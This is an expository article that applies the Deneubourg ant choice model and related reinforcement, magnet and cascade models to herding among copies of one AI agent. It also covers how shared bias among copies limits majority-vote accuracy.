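# Does the Deneubourg choice model predict herding among copies of one AI agent?

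## The ant model, the copies and the question

The Deneubourg choice model, a formula from the study of social insects, gives the probability that an animal facing two options will choose a particular one, based on how many others chose each option before it. Jean-Louis Deneubourg, a theorist at the Free University of Brussels, published it with colleagues in 1990 to explain how Argentine ants behave on a forked bridge. Biologists have since fitted it to other ants, and computer scientists have built search algorithms on the same mechanism. A newer use would be to predict whether many copies of one AI agent converge on one option when they can see each other's choices, whether that option can be wrong, and whether giving some copies more weight prevents this.

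The ants' bridge joins a nest to a food source by two equally long branches. No ant leads, yet after a short period of wavering, nearly all the ants end up on one branch. Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz (2000), in *Ant algorithms and stigmergy*, trace this to pheromone, a scented chemical that ants leave as they walk. The first ants choose at random, and by chance a few more of them take one branch. That branch then smells slightly stronger, so slightly more of the next ants take it. Their pheromone strengthens the smell further, and this feedback works whether or not the branch is a better route.

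### The formula

Let A and B be the numbers of earlier ants that took each branch. The next ant takes branch A with probability

P(A) = (k + A)^n / [(k + A)^n + (k + B)^n]

and branch B otherwise. The counts stand in for scent. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, justify the substitution by assuming that scent builds up in proportion to traffic and that little of it evaporates during an experiment of about an hour.

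The exponent n sets how disproportionately an ant favours the more popular branch. With n = 1 and k = 0, copying is proportional, so a branch that took 60% of the earlier traffic gets the next ant with probability 0.6. The constant k sets how many earlier choices it takes before popularity matters much. It acts like k imaginary ants added to each branch's count, which keep the choice close to even while the real counts are small compared with k.

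Suppose 12 ants have taken A and 8 have taken B, with n = 2. If k = 20, the next ant takes A with probability 32² / (32² + 28²), or about 0.57. If k = 0, the probability is 12² / (12² + 8²), or about 0.69. The second row below shows the results for the same 60–40 split with ten times as many ants.

| Earlier choices | n = 1, k = 0 | n = 2, k = 0 | n = 2, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for A, 8 for B | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
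| 120 for A, 80 for B | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

A already has a share of 0.60. If the next ant's probability of choosing A is above that, A's share tends to grow; if it is below, the share tends to shrink back towards a half. So with n = 2 and k = 20, a 60–40 lead tends to shrink when 20 ants have crossed and to grow when 200 have. The number of crossings at which shrinking turns into growth is the tipping size, which follows from k and n. Dorigo and colleagues report that simulations with k near 20 and n near 2 agreed with the experiments on real ants.

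Biologists fitted those values to the behavior of whole colonies, not single ants. In *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) tracked individual ants in an open arena, recording about 600,000 tracking events. They found that an ant's turn is proportional to the difference in scent between its left and right sides divided by the total scent. That looks like n = 1, which should not be enough to select a branch. They explain that ants also move with some randomness. An ant that aims slightly to the right, with random error around its aim, ends up on the right-hand branch disproportionately often, which reproduces the formula's S-shaped curve.

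If quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve of choices, the formula is harder to read as a description of an ant's senses but easier to apply to AI agents. The agents need not resemble ants internally for the model to work, but their choices must follow the same curve.

### What a copy is

A large language model is a program, trained on a lot of text, that continues any text it receives. An agent is a large language model given a task, instructions and often tools. Copies are agents that run on the same model, usually with the same instructions.

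Sampling is one source of difference between copies. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how widely it draws. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable piece, so two copies with identical input should give identical answers. Above zero, their answers can differ by chance. This randomness may matter less than one would expect, though. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tried temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and saw no substantial change in how agents responded to a majority.

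The other source is context, which is all the text a copy receives, including a role to play, documents, a record of its own past work and the choices of others. In the experiments in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), every population runs on a single model, but each agent gets its own persona, with demographic details such as age and sex as well as favourite kinds of music, and sees the current state of the experiment when its turn comes.

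In one respect, Deneubourg's model fits copies of an AI agent better than it fits ants. The simplest models of insect colonies treat all individuals as identical. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues, in a review that Deneubourg co-wrote, acknowledge that this is inaccurate and that they assume it for clarity. For copies of one language model, the assumption is nearly true. But it also means that the copies share the same biases, which causes a problem later in the comparison.

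Copies also need some way to see one another, and three arrangements are common. A running tally gives the number of choices for each option so far, which is nearly the same as the formula's input. Hashemi and colleagues use a tally that changes after each agent's turn, and their agents exchange no messages and see only the counts. In one condition the software also sorts the options by popularity, which adds a second cue. A list of votes gives every agent's name and current choice, without totals. De Marzo and colleagues use a list and let agents revise their choices. The software repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it everyone else's current opinion but not its own, and asks again. A shared board is a common file or forum where agents leave work for others to find. Biologists call communication through changes to a shared environment stigmergy, and the board is the closest of the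 three to a scent trail, although it can carry reasons as well as votes, which pheromone can't.

These arrangements probably aren't interchangeable. De Marzo and colleagues found that for most models the pull of the majority weakens as the group, and with it the list, gets longer. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to agents misreading a narrow majority when the list is long, though they read a strong one correctly at any length. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and doubted it, because the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length. The two accounts lead to different predictions. If misreading is the cause, the same copies should have no trouble following a narrow majority when they are given the totals.

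### Three things that look like agreement

Suppose that 95 of 100 copies choose option A. An observer who sees only the final count can't tell how that came about.

The copies may have a shared bias, meaning that they all prefer one option before seeing what anyone else chose. De Marzo and colleagues found that when two options were named "Yes" and "No", with no reason to prefer either, the models leaned strongly towards "Yes". If each of a hundred copies picks A 95% of the time when alone, A will get about 95 votes without any contact between the copies.

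The agents may instead have copied one another. From here on, herding means convergence that agents cause by copying one another, whether or not the result is good.

The copies may instead share an error. In this case the question has a right answer, but they all miss it because the same model has the same gap in its knowledge or misreads the same sentence. An observer could easily mistake this for a herd that followed an early mistake. Hiding the votes would break up a herd, but it would not help when a hundred copies each make the same mistake alone.

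Biologists have also had to distinguish a collective decision from a shared preference. In *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié (2012) show how the two can be confused, using a simulation of 26 cockroaches and two shelters, run a thousand times for each setting. When the first shelter is ten times as attractive as the second, most of the cockroaches gather there, even if the rule that makes them respond to one another is switched off. Their final positions therefore can't show whether they influenced each other. When the shelters are identical, the result depends on how strongly the cockroaches respond to one another. They spread evenly if they ignore each other, and a weak response is not enough to produce a choice, but with a stronger response nearly the whole group gathers in one shelter. Jeanson and colleagues conclude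 that a test with identical options has to come before any test with different ones.

A second control for AI agents is to run the same copies without showing them each other's choices, which is easy to do with software. Hashemi and colleagues have 1,440 agents recommend songs without seeing any counts, then measure how far the populations that do see counts depart from that baseline. Both controls are useful because bias and copying can also combine. A slight shared preference can create the early lead that copying then enlarges, in which case neither explains the result alone.

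### Measuring the pull of others

Two quantities make the ants and the agents comparable. Group opinion, m, is the share of the group choosing A minus the share choosing B. It runs from −1 (everyone for B) through 0 (an even split) to +1, and a 60–40 split in favour of A gives m = 0.2. The copying curve is the probability that an agent picks A, plotted against the share of others who picked A or, equivalently, against m. De Marzo and colleagues found that for nearly all of the models they tried the curve follows

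P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and β, which they call the majority force, sets how steep the curve is at an even split. At m = 0.2, a β of 1 gives a probability of 0.60, which just reproduces the existing share, while a β of 2 gives 0.69. Those are the values in the table above for n = 1 and n = 2 with k = 0. Close to an even split, then, and once k no longer matters, Deneubourg's exponent and the majority force are the same thing measured by different people. A shared bias, written h, shows up separately, as a curve that does not pass through one half when the others are evenly divided.

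All of this assumes that it makes no difference who the others are. In *Should I stay or should I go?*, a study of lemurs setting off in groups, Sperber, Kappeler and Fichtel (2019) call copying anonymous when joining depends only on how many have already left, and selective when it depends on which ones. Deneubourg's ant formula is anonymous because every ant's passage adds the same amount to the count. The agents of De Marzo and colleagues see names, but the names are random and so give them no basis for copying some agents more than others.

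Deneubourg later worked on an alternative to anonymous copying. *From Social Network (Centralized vs. Decentralized) to Collective Decision-Making* (Sueur, Deneubourg and Petit, 2012) models a group of ten in which each member divides a fixed amount of attention, equal to 1, among the other nine. If the split is even, each of the others gets one ninth and only the number already moving matters, which is anonymous copying. At the opposite extreme, everyone else gives all their attention to one central individual, and whether they follow depends on what that individual does. Any split between these extremes is differentiated copying. Engineers can impose differentiated copying on AI agents by telling copies whom to pay attention to or by giving some votes more weight than others.

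### Four tests

If Deneubourg's model describes copies of an AI agent, four things should be true of them, and each could turn out false.

For herding, the copying curve should be steep enough. This condition is the easiest to check because it takes only one agent. An experimenter shows the agent invented splits, records how often it picks A, and measures the slope, β, at an even split. Agents that keep revising their choices amplify a small lead if β is above 1 and let it decay if β is below 1. A slope measured with a list of 50 names is weak evidence of the slope for a list of 1,000 or for a tally.

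If the model holds, convergence should depend on group size as the formula predicts. When k is well above zero and n is above 1, small groups stay divided and large ones settle on one option. De Marzo and colleagues report the opposite pattern, in which the majority force weakens as groups grow, so small groups agree and large ones fail to. The model could therefore fit the choice curve at one group size and still be wrong about what happens as the group grows.

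If the agents copy one another, repeated runs with equal options should end on different sides, whereas a shared bias would put every run on the same side. Jeanson and colleagues note that when animals choose between two identical options, the outcomes over many repeats form a U shape, with most groups nearly all on one side or nearly all on the other. Equal options are hard to arrange for a language model because a word such as "Yes" can bias its choice, so De Marzo and colleagues use meaningless letters and swap them at random between turns. Hashemi and colleagues use 48 songs that differ in appeal, so they instead test whether eight separate populations differ from one another by more than two random halves of the blind population do. A failure to diverge doesn't rule out copying, because a group that is too small to tip will stay divided even if its members copy.

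In the Deneubourg model, an early lead should persist. When experimenters gave ants a long branch and added a shorter one 30 minutes later, the colony stayed on the long one. For AI agents, Hashemi and colleagues measure how well the choices of the first 30 agents in each population predict the choices of everyone after them. The early favourite may simply be what all the copies like, so they also check whether those 30 agents predict later popularity better than the blind population does. A more direct test would be to give the early lead to an option that the copies tend not to choose when left alone.

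## Theory of anonymous copying: when a group tips to one option

The choice formula in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant* (Deneubourg, Aron and Goss, 1990) gives only the next individual's choice. The group's behavior also depends on whether old choices are replaced or kept. When agents vote on a shared list and can change their votes, each new choice replaces an old one. On a running tally of downloads, every choice stays. The tipping number is the same in both cases, but it is a number of agents for the list and a number of past choices for the tally.

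### Agents that keep revising

Suppose that N agents each support A or B and revise one at a time, in random order, in view of the current split. If the group opinion is m, A has N(1 + m)/2 supporters and B has N(1 − m)/2. Putting these counts into Deneubourg's formula and cancelling the common factor leaves

P(A) = (1 + rm)^n / [(1 + rm)^n + (1 − rm)^n], where r = N/(N + 2k)

Here r is the fraction of the votes that are real, once the formula has added k imaginary ones to each side. When m is small, (1 + rm)^n is close to 1 + nrm, so P(A) is close to ½(1 + nrm). An agent that faces a group opinion of m therefore answers, on average, with an opinion of nr times m. That multiplier is the slope of the copying curve at an even split:

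slope = nN / (N + 2k)

A lead grows if this slope is above 1 and decays if it is below 1, so setting the slope equal to 1 and solving for N gives the tipping size:

N = 2k / (n − 1)

With n = 1 there is no tipping size, because for any positive k the slope stays below 1 however many agents join.

Biologists fitted k = 20 and n = 2 to Argentine ants, which gives a tipping size of 40. A group of 20 has a slope of 0.67, so if everyone revises once, a lead of 2 votes shrinks to about 1.3 on average. A group of 100 has a slope of 1.43, so if all 100 agents revised at the same moment in each round, a lead of 10 votes would grow to about 14, then 20, then 28. The growth slows as the split becomes lopsided, and the group settles at about 96 to 4.

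The formula also gives that resting point. The split stops moving when the probability of choosing A equals A's share. For n = 2, this happens at an uneven split only when the two camps' sizes multiply to k². If k = 20, the product must be 400, so a group of 100 settles at about 96 and 4, and a group of 50 at 40 and 10. Groups smaller than 40 can settle only at an even split, because two numbers that add up to less than 40 can't have a product of 400. The four dissenters in the group of 100 can change from round to round, because each agent has about a 4% chance of picking B on each turn.

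These are averages, and chance matters a good deal in a group of only 20. With k = 20 and n = 2, the slope is well below 1, yet over the long run the group spends about one eighth of its time split 16–4 or more unevenly. Twenty agents tossing coins would be that uneven only about 1% of the time. A single snapshot of 16–4 is therefore decent evidence that the agents are copying each other, but it doesn't do much to show that the group has tipped.

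The tipping size rises with the number of options. Nicolis and Deneubourg (1999), in *Emerging patterns and food recruitment in ants*, analysed the model for any number of food sources. They found that a colony may concentrate on one source or on several, depending on its surroundings, without any ant changing its behaviour. Repeating the slope calculation for s options gives a tipping size of sk/(n − 1). With the ants' values, an even spread over the 48 songs that Hashemi and colleagues offered would stay stable until there were 960 choices to copy.

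### Choices that accumulate

If each agent instead chooses once and nobody withdraws a vote, the same calculation applies after t choices, with t in place of N. A's lead as a share of all votes therefore tends to grow once t passes 2k/(n − 1), which is again 40 choices for the ants' values. Before that, A's lead over B may well grow in votes while A's percentage falls.

The long-run outcome depends on the exponent n. When n = 1, the model is a Pólya urn, which holds balls of two colours. After each random draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains that the proportion of each colour converges to a limit that varies randomly from run to run. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely. Deneubourg's k is the number of balls of each colour at the start. For k = 20, the final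 share has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of about 0.08, so about two thirds of runs end with A's share between 42% and 58%.

If a thousand agents chose independently between two equal options, each option's share would vary across replicate runs with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Separate populations of proportional copiers would differ from one another by several times that, and the differences would last, but no population would come close to converging. Divergence between runs is therefore a sign that agents copy, but it doesn't show that they copy strongly enough to tip a group.

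With n = 2, one option eventually gets nearly all the choices. Mathematicians had already proved the stronger result that, for any n above 1, every new choice after some point goes to the same option. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) starts from this result.

The proof treats each option as collecting votes on its own clock, where an option with j votes waits an average of 1/(k + j)^n for the next one. Reading the votes off both clocks in order of arrival reproduces the choice formula exactly. With k = 20 and n = 2, the average waits are 1/20², 1/21², 1/22² and so on, which add up to about 0.05, so each option would collect infinitely many votes in a finite time. One option gets there first, and the other never gets more than the finite number of votes it has at that moment. With n = 1, the average waits are 1/20, 1/21, 1/22 and so on. Their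 sum grows without limit, so neither option collects infinitely many votes in a finite time, and both keep getting votes.

Tipping can take a very long time, though. Suppose A leads 24 to 16 after 40 choices, with k = 20 and n = 2. If chance plays no further part, A's share goes from 60% to about 67% after 200 choices, 86% after 1,000 and 98% after 10,000. With n = 1, the same start leads to an average final share of 55%, because the 20 imaginary votes on each side never stop counting. The accumulating version is slow because old votes stay in the tally, whereas a revising group can change its early choices.

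According to Oliveira, for any exponent n above 1, the probability that the losing option still holds some fixed share of the votes, say 40%, after t choices falls roughly as t^(1−n). Doubling the number of choices therefore halves this probability when n = 2, but halving it when n = 1.1 takes about a thousand times as many choices. An experimenter who runs a few hundred agents with an exponent only slightly above 1 would see results very like those of a Pólya urn, and could wrongly conclude that the group never converges.

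A lead is hard to reverse once many votes have been cast. Oliveira proves that if one option has 52% of a large number of votes, its share will almost certainly never drop to 51%. This holds whatever produced the lead, including luck, so when options differ in quality, the danger is that early choices happen to favor the worse one.

Agents often act in parallel, so many of them read the same count before any of their choices are added to it. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) covers this case by letting the number of new choices per round vary. With an exponent above 1, one option's share still goes to 100%, no matter how fast the number of choices per round grows. If that number grows fast enough, the weaker option may still receive occasional choices forever. Deciding in batches therefore delays the feedback but doesn't remove it.

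### A close relative from the physics of magnets

De Marzo and colleagues point out that the curve they fitted to their agents, P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)], also gives the probability that an atom points up in the Curie–Weiss model, perhaps the simplest model of a magnet. Each atom points up or down. The average direction of all the others pulls on it, while heat disturbs it. The majority force β is the inverse of the temperature, so a cold magnet corresponds to agents that follow the majority closely. Biologists have also used magnet models. According to *Phase Transitions and Criticality in the Collective Behavior of Animals* (2022), these can describe animals' choices between two options, though most models of such decisions use a quorum, a number of committed neighbours at which an individual switches.

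Deneubourg's formula can be rewritten to look almost the same. The average opinion of the next agent to choose, 2P − 1, is

- tanh(βm) in the magnet model
- tanh(n · artanh(rm)) in Deneubourg's, where artanh undoes tanh and r is again N/(N + 2k)

For small x, artanh(x) is nearly x, so the two curves coincide close to an even split when β = nN/(N + 2k), and both tip when the slope passes 1. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* includes a proof for the magnet law. Crossing the threshold does not by itself make a group nearly unanimous. At β = 1.05, for example, the group settles at a split of only about 68 to 32.

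In Deneubourg's formula, copying strengthens as the group grows because the k imaginary votes matter less, whereas with a fixed β the strength of copying does not depend on the number of agents. The table compares the two for k = 20 and n = 2, with β set to match Deneubourg's slope in a group of 100. It leaves out chance fluctuations.

| Group size | Slope in Deneubourg's formula | Settled share of the leading option | Settled share if β is fixed at 1.43 |
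|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 50% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.11 | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 1.43 | 96% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.92 | over 99.9% | 91% |

The two rules differ even more on full unanimity. Under the magnet law, an agent facing a unanimous group dissents with probability about e^(−2β). A group of N then has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters, which is fewer than one only if β is above half the natural logarithm of N, or about 2.3 for 100 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the group's fluctuations. Larger groups therefore need stronger copying to reach unanimity, and a β of 2 would leave about 18 dissenters among 1,000 agents. Deneubourg's formula with n = 2 gives about k²/N dissenters in a large group, which for k = 20 is fewer than one among 1,000.

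Therefore, if β is fixed above 1, no group is too large to form a majority. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* concludes that there is a limit on the size of groups that can agree only if β falls below 1 as the group grows, as it does for several language models.

Even a clear size effect may not identify the rule that agents follow. Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *The Trail Less Traveled*, simulated colonies of 5 to 2,000 ants foraging at four identical food patches, with 100 runs for each colony size and rule. Under Deneubourg's formula with n = 2 and k between 1 and 6, larger colonies concentrated more on one patch. With k = 0, the choice curve has the same shape at every colony size, and larger colonies concentrated somewhat less, probably because they start out more evenly spread and lose their weaker trails more slowly. Under a third rule, ants ranked the trails and took the strongest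 75% of the time. Colony size then made no difference, and the final concentration reflected the 75%. The ranking rule is relevant to software that sorts options by popularity, because an option's position in the list depends on the order of the vote counts, not their size.

Lanan and colleagues also made the simulated ants unable to notice small differences in scent. Colonies then had to reach a minimum size before they concentrated on one patch, under every rule, including k = 0. The same percentage lead contains more scent in a larger colony, so the ants notice it more easily. A tipping size could therefore come from a positive k, coarse perception, or both, and it is hard to tell which by watching groups alone. For language models that misread long lists of votes, a perceptual limit would have the opposite effect, making a lead harder to notice in a larger group.

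### Small groups that agree by chance

A slope below 1 means the average agent does not amplify a lead. A group can still be nearly unanimous most of the time if its members almost never choose independently.

The economist Alan Kirman described this case using ants. When one forager meets another, it can convert it to its own food source, and occasionally an ant switches on its own. *Noise-induced manifolds* (2026) classes this as neutral copying because recruitment favours neither source. Conversions are equally likely in both directions, whatever the current split, so copying doesn't change the split on average. Chance can still carry all the ants to one source. They then stay there until one switches on its own and recruitment can start again, because no ants are left at the other source to recruit them back.

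In *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies*, Biancalani, Dyson and McKane (2013) showed that a colony tips to one option when it has fewer than 1/ε members, where ε is the rate of lone switching relative to recruitment. In simulations with ε = 1/1,000, a colony of 500 usually had nearly all its members at one option or the other, while a colony of 1,500 was usually split almost evenly. Deneubourg's formula with n = 2 and k = 20 gives the opposite effect of size, with larger groups more likely to agree.

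The two models are nevertheless compatible. With n = 1, Deneubourg's formula is equivalent to copying one vote chosen at random from N real votes and 2k imaginary ones. An agent therefore copies a real agent with probability N/(N + 2k) and tosses a coin otherwise. The version where agents revise their choices then favours the extremes when k is below 1. A fixed rate of lone switching corresponds to k = Nε, which is below 1 exactly when N is below 1/ε.

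For AI agents that each copy one other agent at random 99 times in 100 and otherwise toss a coin, the critical size is about 200. Fifty such agents would look like a herd at almost any moment, but their agreement would not last as long as that of a group that has tipped, because the whole group would occasionally drift to the other option. Biancalani and colleagues propose estimating both ε and the critical size from the average time between such switches, measured at several group sizes. This would work for agents too, provided the options stayed the same during the measurement. *Noise-induced manifolds* also models a food source that runs down as the colony uses it. In that case, the colony becomes more likely to leave the longer it stays, and the intervals between switches are less random.

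### Seeing only a few others

So far, every agent has seen how the whole group is split. If each agent instead sees only a few others, picked at random each time, sample size has the effect that group size had.

An agent that sees only one other agent can at most copy it. It then picks A with a probability equal to A's share, which gives a slope of 1, so a lead neither grows nor shrinks on average.

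An agent that sees two others' choices and ignores its own current opinion does not amplify a majority. It sees A twice, B twice or one of each, and only a matching pair can move it, because a split pair favours neither side. If p is A's share, the chance of seeing two As minus the chance of seeing two Bs is p² − (1 − p)², which equals 2p − 1, or m. So even an agent that always follows a matching pair has a slope of exactly 1. An agent that keeps its current opinion when the two others disagree does amplify, because it is in effect following a majority of three that includes itself. Whether an agent's instructions mention its own previous vote can therefore affect whether it amplifies a majority.

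Three is the smallest sample of others that can tip a group on its own. With n = 2 and k = 0, an agent that sees two As and one B picks A with probability 4/5, and one that sees three As always picks A. Weighting these probabilities by how often each sample occurs near an even split gives a slope of 1.2. An agent that follows the majority of its sample has a slope of 1.5 with a sample of three, about 1.9 with five, and about 2.5 with nine.

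The effect of k is much larger in small samples. In a sample of three, a k of 1 lowers the slope from 1.2 to 0.95, which is enough to prevent tipping. Group size doesn't affect the slope. It is the same for a million agents that each see three others as for a few dozen that do, and the only difference is that chance fluctuations matter less in the larger group.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that consults one source repeatedly. Suppose an agent reads the full tally, drafts three answers independently and submits the most common one. Near an even split, its slope is 1.5 times that of a single draft. Something similar seems to happen in the ants that Perna and colleagues tracked. Each turn is proportional, but when an ant meets the trail repeatedly, the turns add up to a disproportionate response. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* (Sumpter, Mann and Perna, 2012)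 adds that the turns are weaker when the total scent is low, much as n = 1 with a positive k would give. An experimenter who measures the copying curve from single answers may therefore underestimate its steepness for agents that consult the source several times before answering.

All this fails if each agent always sees the same few neighbours. Local clusters of agreement can then persist, so the overall split may not match what a particular agent sees. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* argues that in such cases the error of a model built on the group average doesn't shrink as the group grows.

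### Forgetting old choices

Pheromone evaporates, and software can delete old posts or show only recent ones. Old choices then drop out and the total stops growing, which makes the accumulating version more like the revising one.

Nicolis, Detrain, Deneubourg and colleagues (2003) added evaporation to the model in *Optimality of Collective Choices*. The scent on each trail rises with every ant that takes it and decays at a constant rate. The total scent across the trails settles at the rate at which ants arrive, times the scent each ant leaves, times the average life of the scent. For n = 2, the even split becomes unstable when that total exceeds 2k. This is the same threshold as the tipping size, but measured in traces that have not yet evaporated instead of agents.

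One of their settings uses the k of 6 measured in the black garden ant *Lasius niger*. An ant arrives every 100 seconds on average and the scent lasts 40 minutes on average, so if each ant leaves one unit, the two trails hold about 24 units in total. That is twice the threshold of 12, and traffic settles at about 93% on one trail and 7% on the other. If ants followed the same choice rule but arrived half as often, or the scent lasted half as long, the total would be exactly at the threshold and neither trail would win.

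A shared board for AI agents could work in the same way. If posts expire after an hour and agents copy as the ants in Deneubourg's experiment did, the group tips to one option when agents post more than 40 choices an hour and stays divided when they post fewer. A shorter memory also makes a mistake easier to undo, because votes for the early favourite expire instead of staying on a permanent tally. A group above the threshold may still not change course, however, because its members keep adding new votes for the option they are copying.

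Nicolis and colleagues also simulated colonies choosing between a rich source and a poorer one, with 30,000 runs for each setting. Copying helped the colonies select the rich source, most reliably when each ant left an intermediate amount of scent. A weak trail leaves the colony divided, while a strong one presumably commits it to whichever source the first few ants happened to find. Nicolis and colleagues caution that they have no proof that the optimum comes from the tipping point itself. Many ants leaving a little scent each also did better than a few leaving a lot, even when the total was the same, because each early choice then had little influence.

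### Copying and inferring

Deneubourg's formula does not depend on why others chose as they did, but those reasons are central to a different theory of herding from economics. Two 1992 papers present versions of it: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In both, the agents are rational, and each has some private evidence about which option is better, sees what earlier agents chose but not their evidence, and works out what those choices imply.

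Suppose that each agent's private evidence is right 70% of the time, and that an agent follows its own evidence when its information is evenly balanced. The first agent follows its evidence. If the first two agents both choose A, the third infers that both had evidence for A. Even if its own evidence favors B, two pieces outweigh one, so it also chooses A. The fourth agent knows that the third would have chosen A regardless, so it learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third. Every later agent also chooses A. This is an information cascade, and it begins as soon as one option is two choices ahead. The herd settles on the worse option about 16% of the time. A lone agent would be wrong 30% of the time, but a hundred agents who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong.

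In Deneubourg's ant formula, by contrast, with k = 20 and n = 2, a lead of two choices to none raises the probability of following only from 0.50 to 0.55, and the leading option's share tends to grow only after about 40 choices have been made. A cascade has no comparable tipping size. It is also easier to reverse, because a rational agent knows that a thousand followers may be relying on only two pieces of evidence, so a little new public evidence can overturn the herd at any time. In Deneubourg's model, every follower adds as much to the trail as the first ant did, so a longer trail is harder to reverse.

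Experiments with copies of one AI agent can help distinguish inference from anonymous copying. When the copies have each read different documents, their choices carry information and a cascade is possible. When they all have the same model and context, another copy's vote gives the agent almost no new information, and a hundred votes give little more than one. A rational agent that knew this would mostly ignore the tally, but an agent that follows Deneubourg's formula would still copy it. An experimenter could therefore show the agent the same counts twice, saying once that the voters had read different documents and once that they were copies of the agent with no additional information. Inference predicts a much flatter curve in the second condition, while anonymous copying predicts no change.

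## Theory of shared bias: why copies can agree, and err, without copying

The models so far assume that agents have no preference between the options. Copies of one language model often share a preference, which can make a majority vote wrong even if they never see one another's answers. If the copies also follow one another, the shared bias affects which option the group settles on and how hard it is to change that choice.

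### The test with equal options

In the cockroach simulation by Jeanson and colleagues, a single rule explains why copying shows up only when the shelters are equal. In any given second, a cockroach leaves its shelter with probability

Q = σ / (k + X^η)

Here X is the number of cockroaches in the shelter, k is the shelter's attractiveness and σ sets the overall pace. The exponent η sets how strongly the presence of others keeps a cockroach in the shelter. When η = 0, X^η equals 1 no matter how many others are there, so each cockroach behaves as if it were alone.

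Suppose k is 60 in one shelter and 6 in the other, and η = 0. A cockroach then leaves the better shelter with probability σ/61 and the worse one with probability σ/7, so it spends about 90% of its time in the better one. On average, 23 of the 26 cockroaches are there. In the simulations, raising η to 1 or 2 gave similar results.

Equal shelters give a different result. The number in each shelter is steady when departures from the two balance, so that X₁/(k + X₁^η) = X₂/(k + X₂^η). With η = 1 and any positive k, only an even split satisfies this equation. With η = 2, an uneven split also satisfies it if X₁X₂ = k. For a group of 26 and k = 6, that split is about 25.8 to 0.2, so nearly the whole group ends up in one shelter.

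AI models can also agree this strongly without any contact. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading system that asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each day whether to buy or sell large US-listed stocks. None of the models saw the others' answers. When all three recommended either buying or selling the same stock in a calm market, they unanimously recommended buying 97% of the time. The figure probably overstates their agreement, because it leaves out cases where any of them advised holding. Still, copies of a single model have even more in common than these three models do.

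### Majority votes among copies that never meet

Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently. Copies can violate the independence condition without seeing each other's votes.

Suppose that each question has two possible answers. On the 60% of questions that are easy, each copy is right with probability 0.9. On the other 40%, something in the question misleads the model, and each copy is right with probability 0.4. A single copy is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. A majority of 25 copies is almost always right on the easy questions but right on only about 15% of the misleading ones, so it is right 66% of the time overall. The table compares this with voters who are right 70% of the time on every question and err independently.

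| Number of voters | Majority of copies is right | Majority of independent voters is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 72% | 78% |
| 5 | 72% | 84% |
| 11 | 70% | 92% |
| 25 | 66% | 98% |
| 101 | 61% | over 99.9% |

A few extra copies help by removing chance errors on easy questions. Adding more copies after that gains little on those questions and makes a wrong majority more likely on misleading ones. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy could rise and then fall in this way when they took majority votes over repeated calls to GPT-3.5, and they attribute this to the same mixture of easy and hard questions.

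Aksu (2026) proves a general version in *Odds Law*. As the number of voters grows, the majority ends up wrong on exactly those questions where each voter is right less than half the time. In the example, those are 40% of the questions, so the majority's accuracy falls towards 60%. If each voter were right more than half the time on every question, the majority would approach perfect accuracy, even if some questions were much harder than others.

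With more than two answers to choose from, a majority vote can be right even when individual accuracy is low, provided the wrong votes are spread over many answers. But wrong votes may cluster on one answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### How many independent voices

A common way to express this loss is the effective number of independent voices. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the correlation between the scores of two copies. The average score of N copies has a variance 1 + (N − 1)r times as large as it would have if their errors were independent. The N copies therefore give an average only as steady as that of

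N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent voters. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that r can be estimated by asking each question only twice. It equals the rate at which both answers are right, minus the square of the single-answer accuracy, all divided by accuracy times (1 − accuracy). In the example, both answers are right 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 55% of the time. That gives r = (0.55 − 0.49)/0.21, or about 0.29, so 25 copies count as 3.2 independent voices and a thousand copies as 3.5. No number of copies can exceed 1/r.

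The correlation depends on the set of questions as well as the model. On any one question, the 25 copies in the example err independently. Their scores are correlated only because some questions are harder for all of them. If an experimenter removed the misleading questions, r would drop to zero, even though the model had not changed.

The effective number also doesn't determine how accurate the vote is. Suppose that copies are always right on 40% of the questions and right 51% of the time on the rest. A single copy is then right 71% of the time and r is 0.28, almost the same as before. But the majority of 10,000 copies would now be right on about 99% of the questions, and the majority of a larger group on even more. For the original example, with single-answer accuracy of 70% and r = 0.286, Liu's bounds allow the vote's accuracy to approach anything from 40% to 100% as the number of votes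 goes to infinity. To find out where in that range it falls, an experimenter has to ask each question enough times to see whether the model is right less than half the time on some of them.

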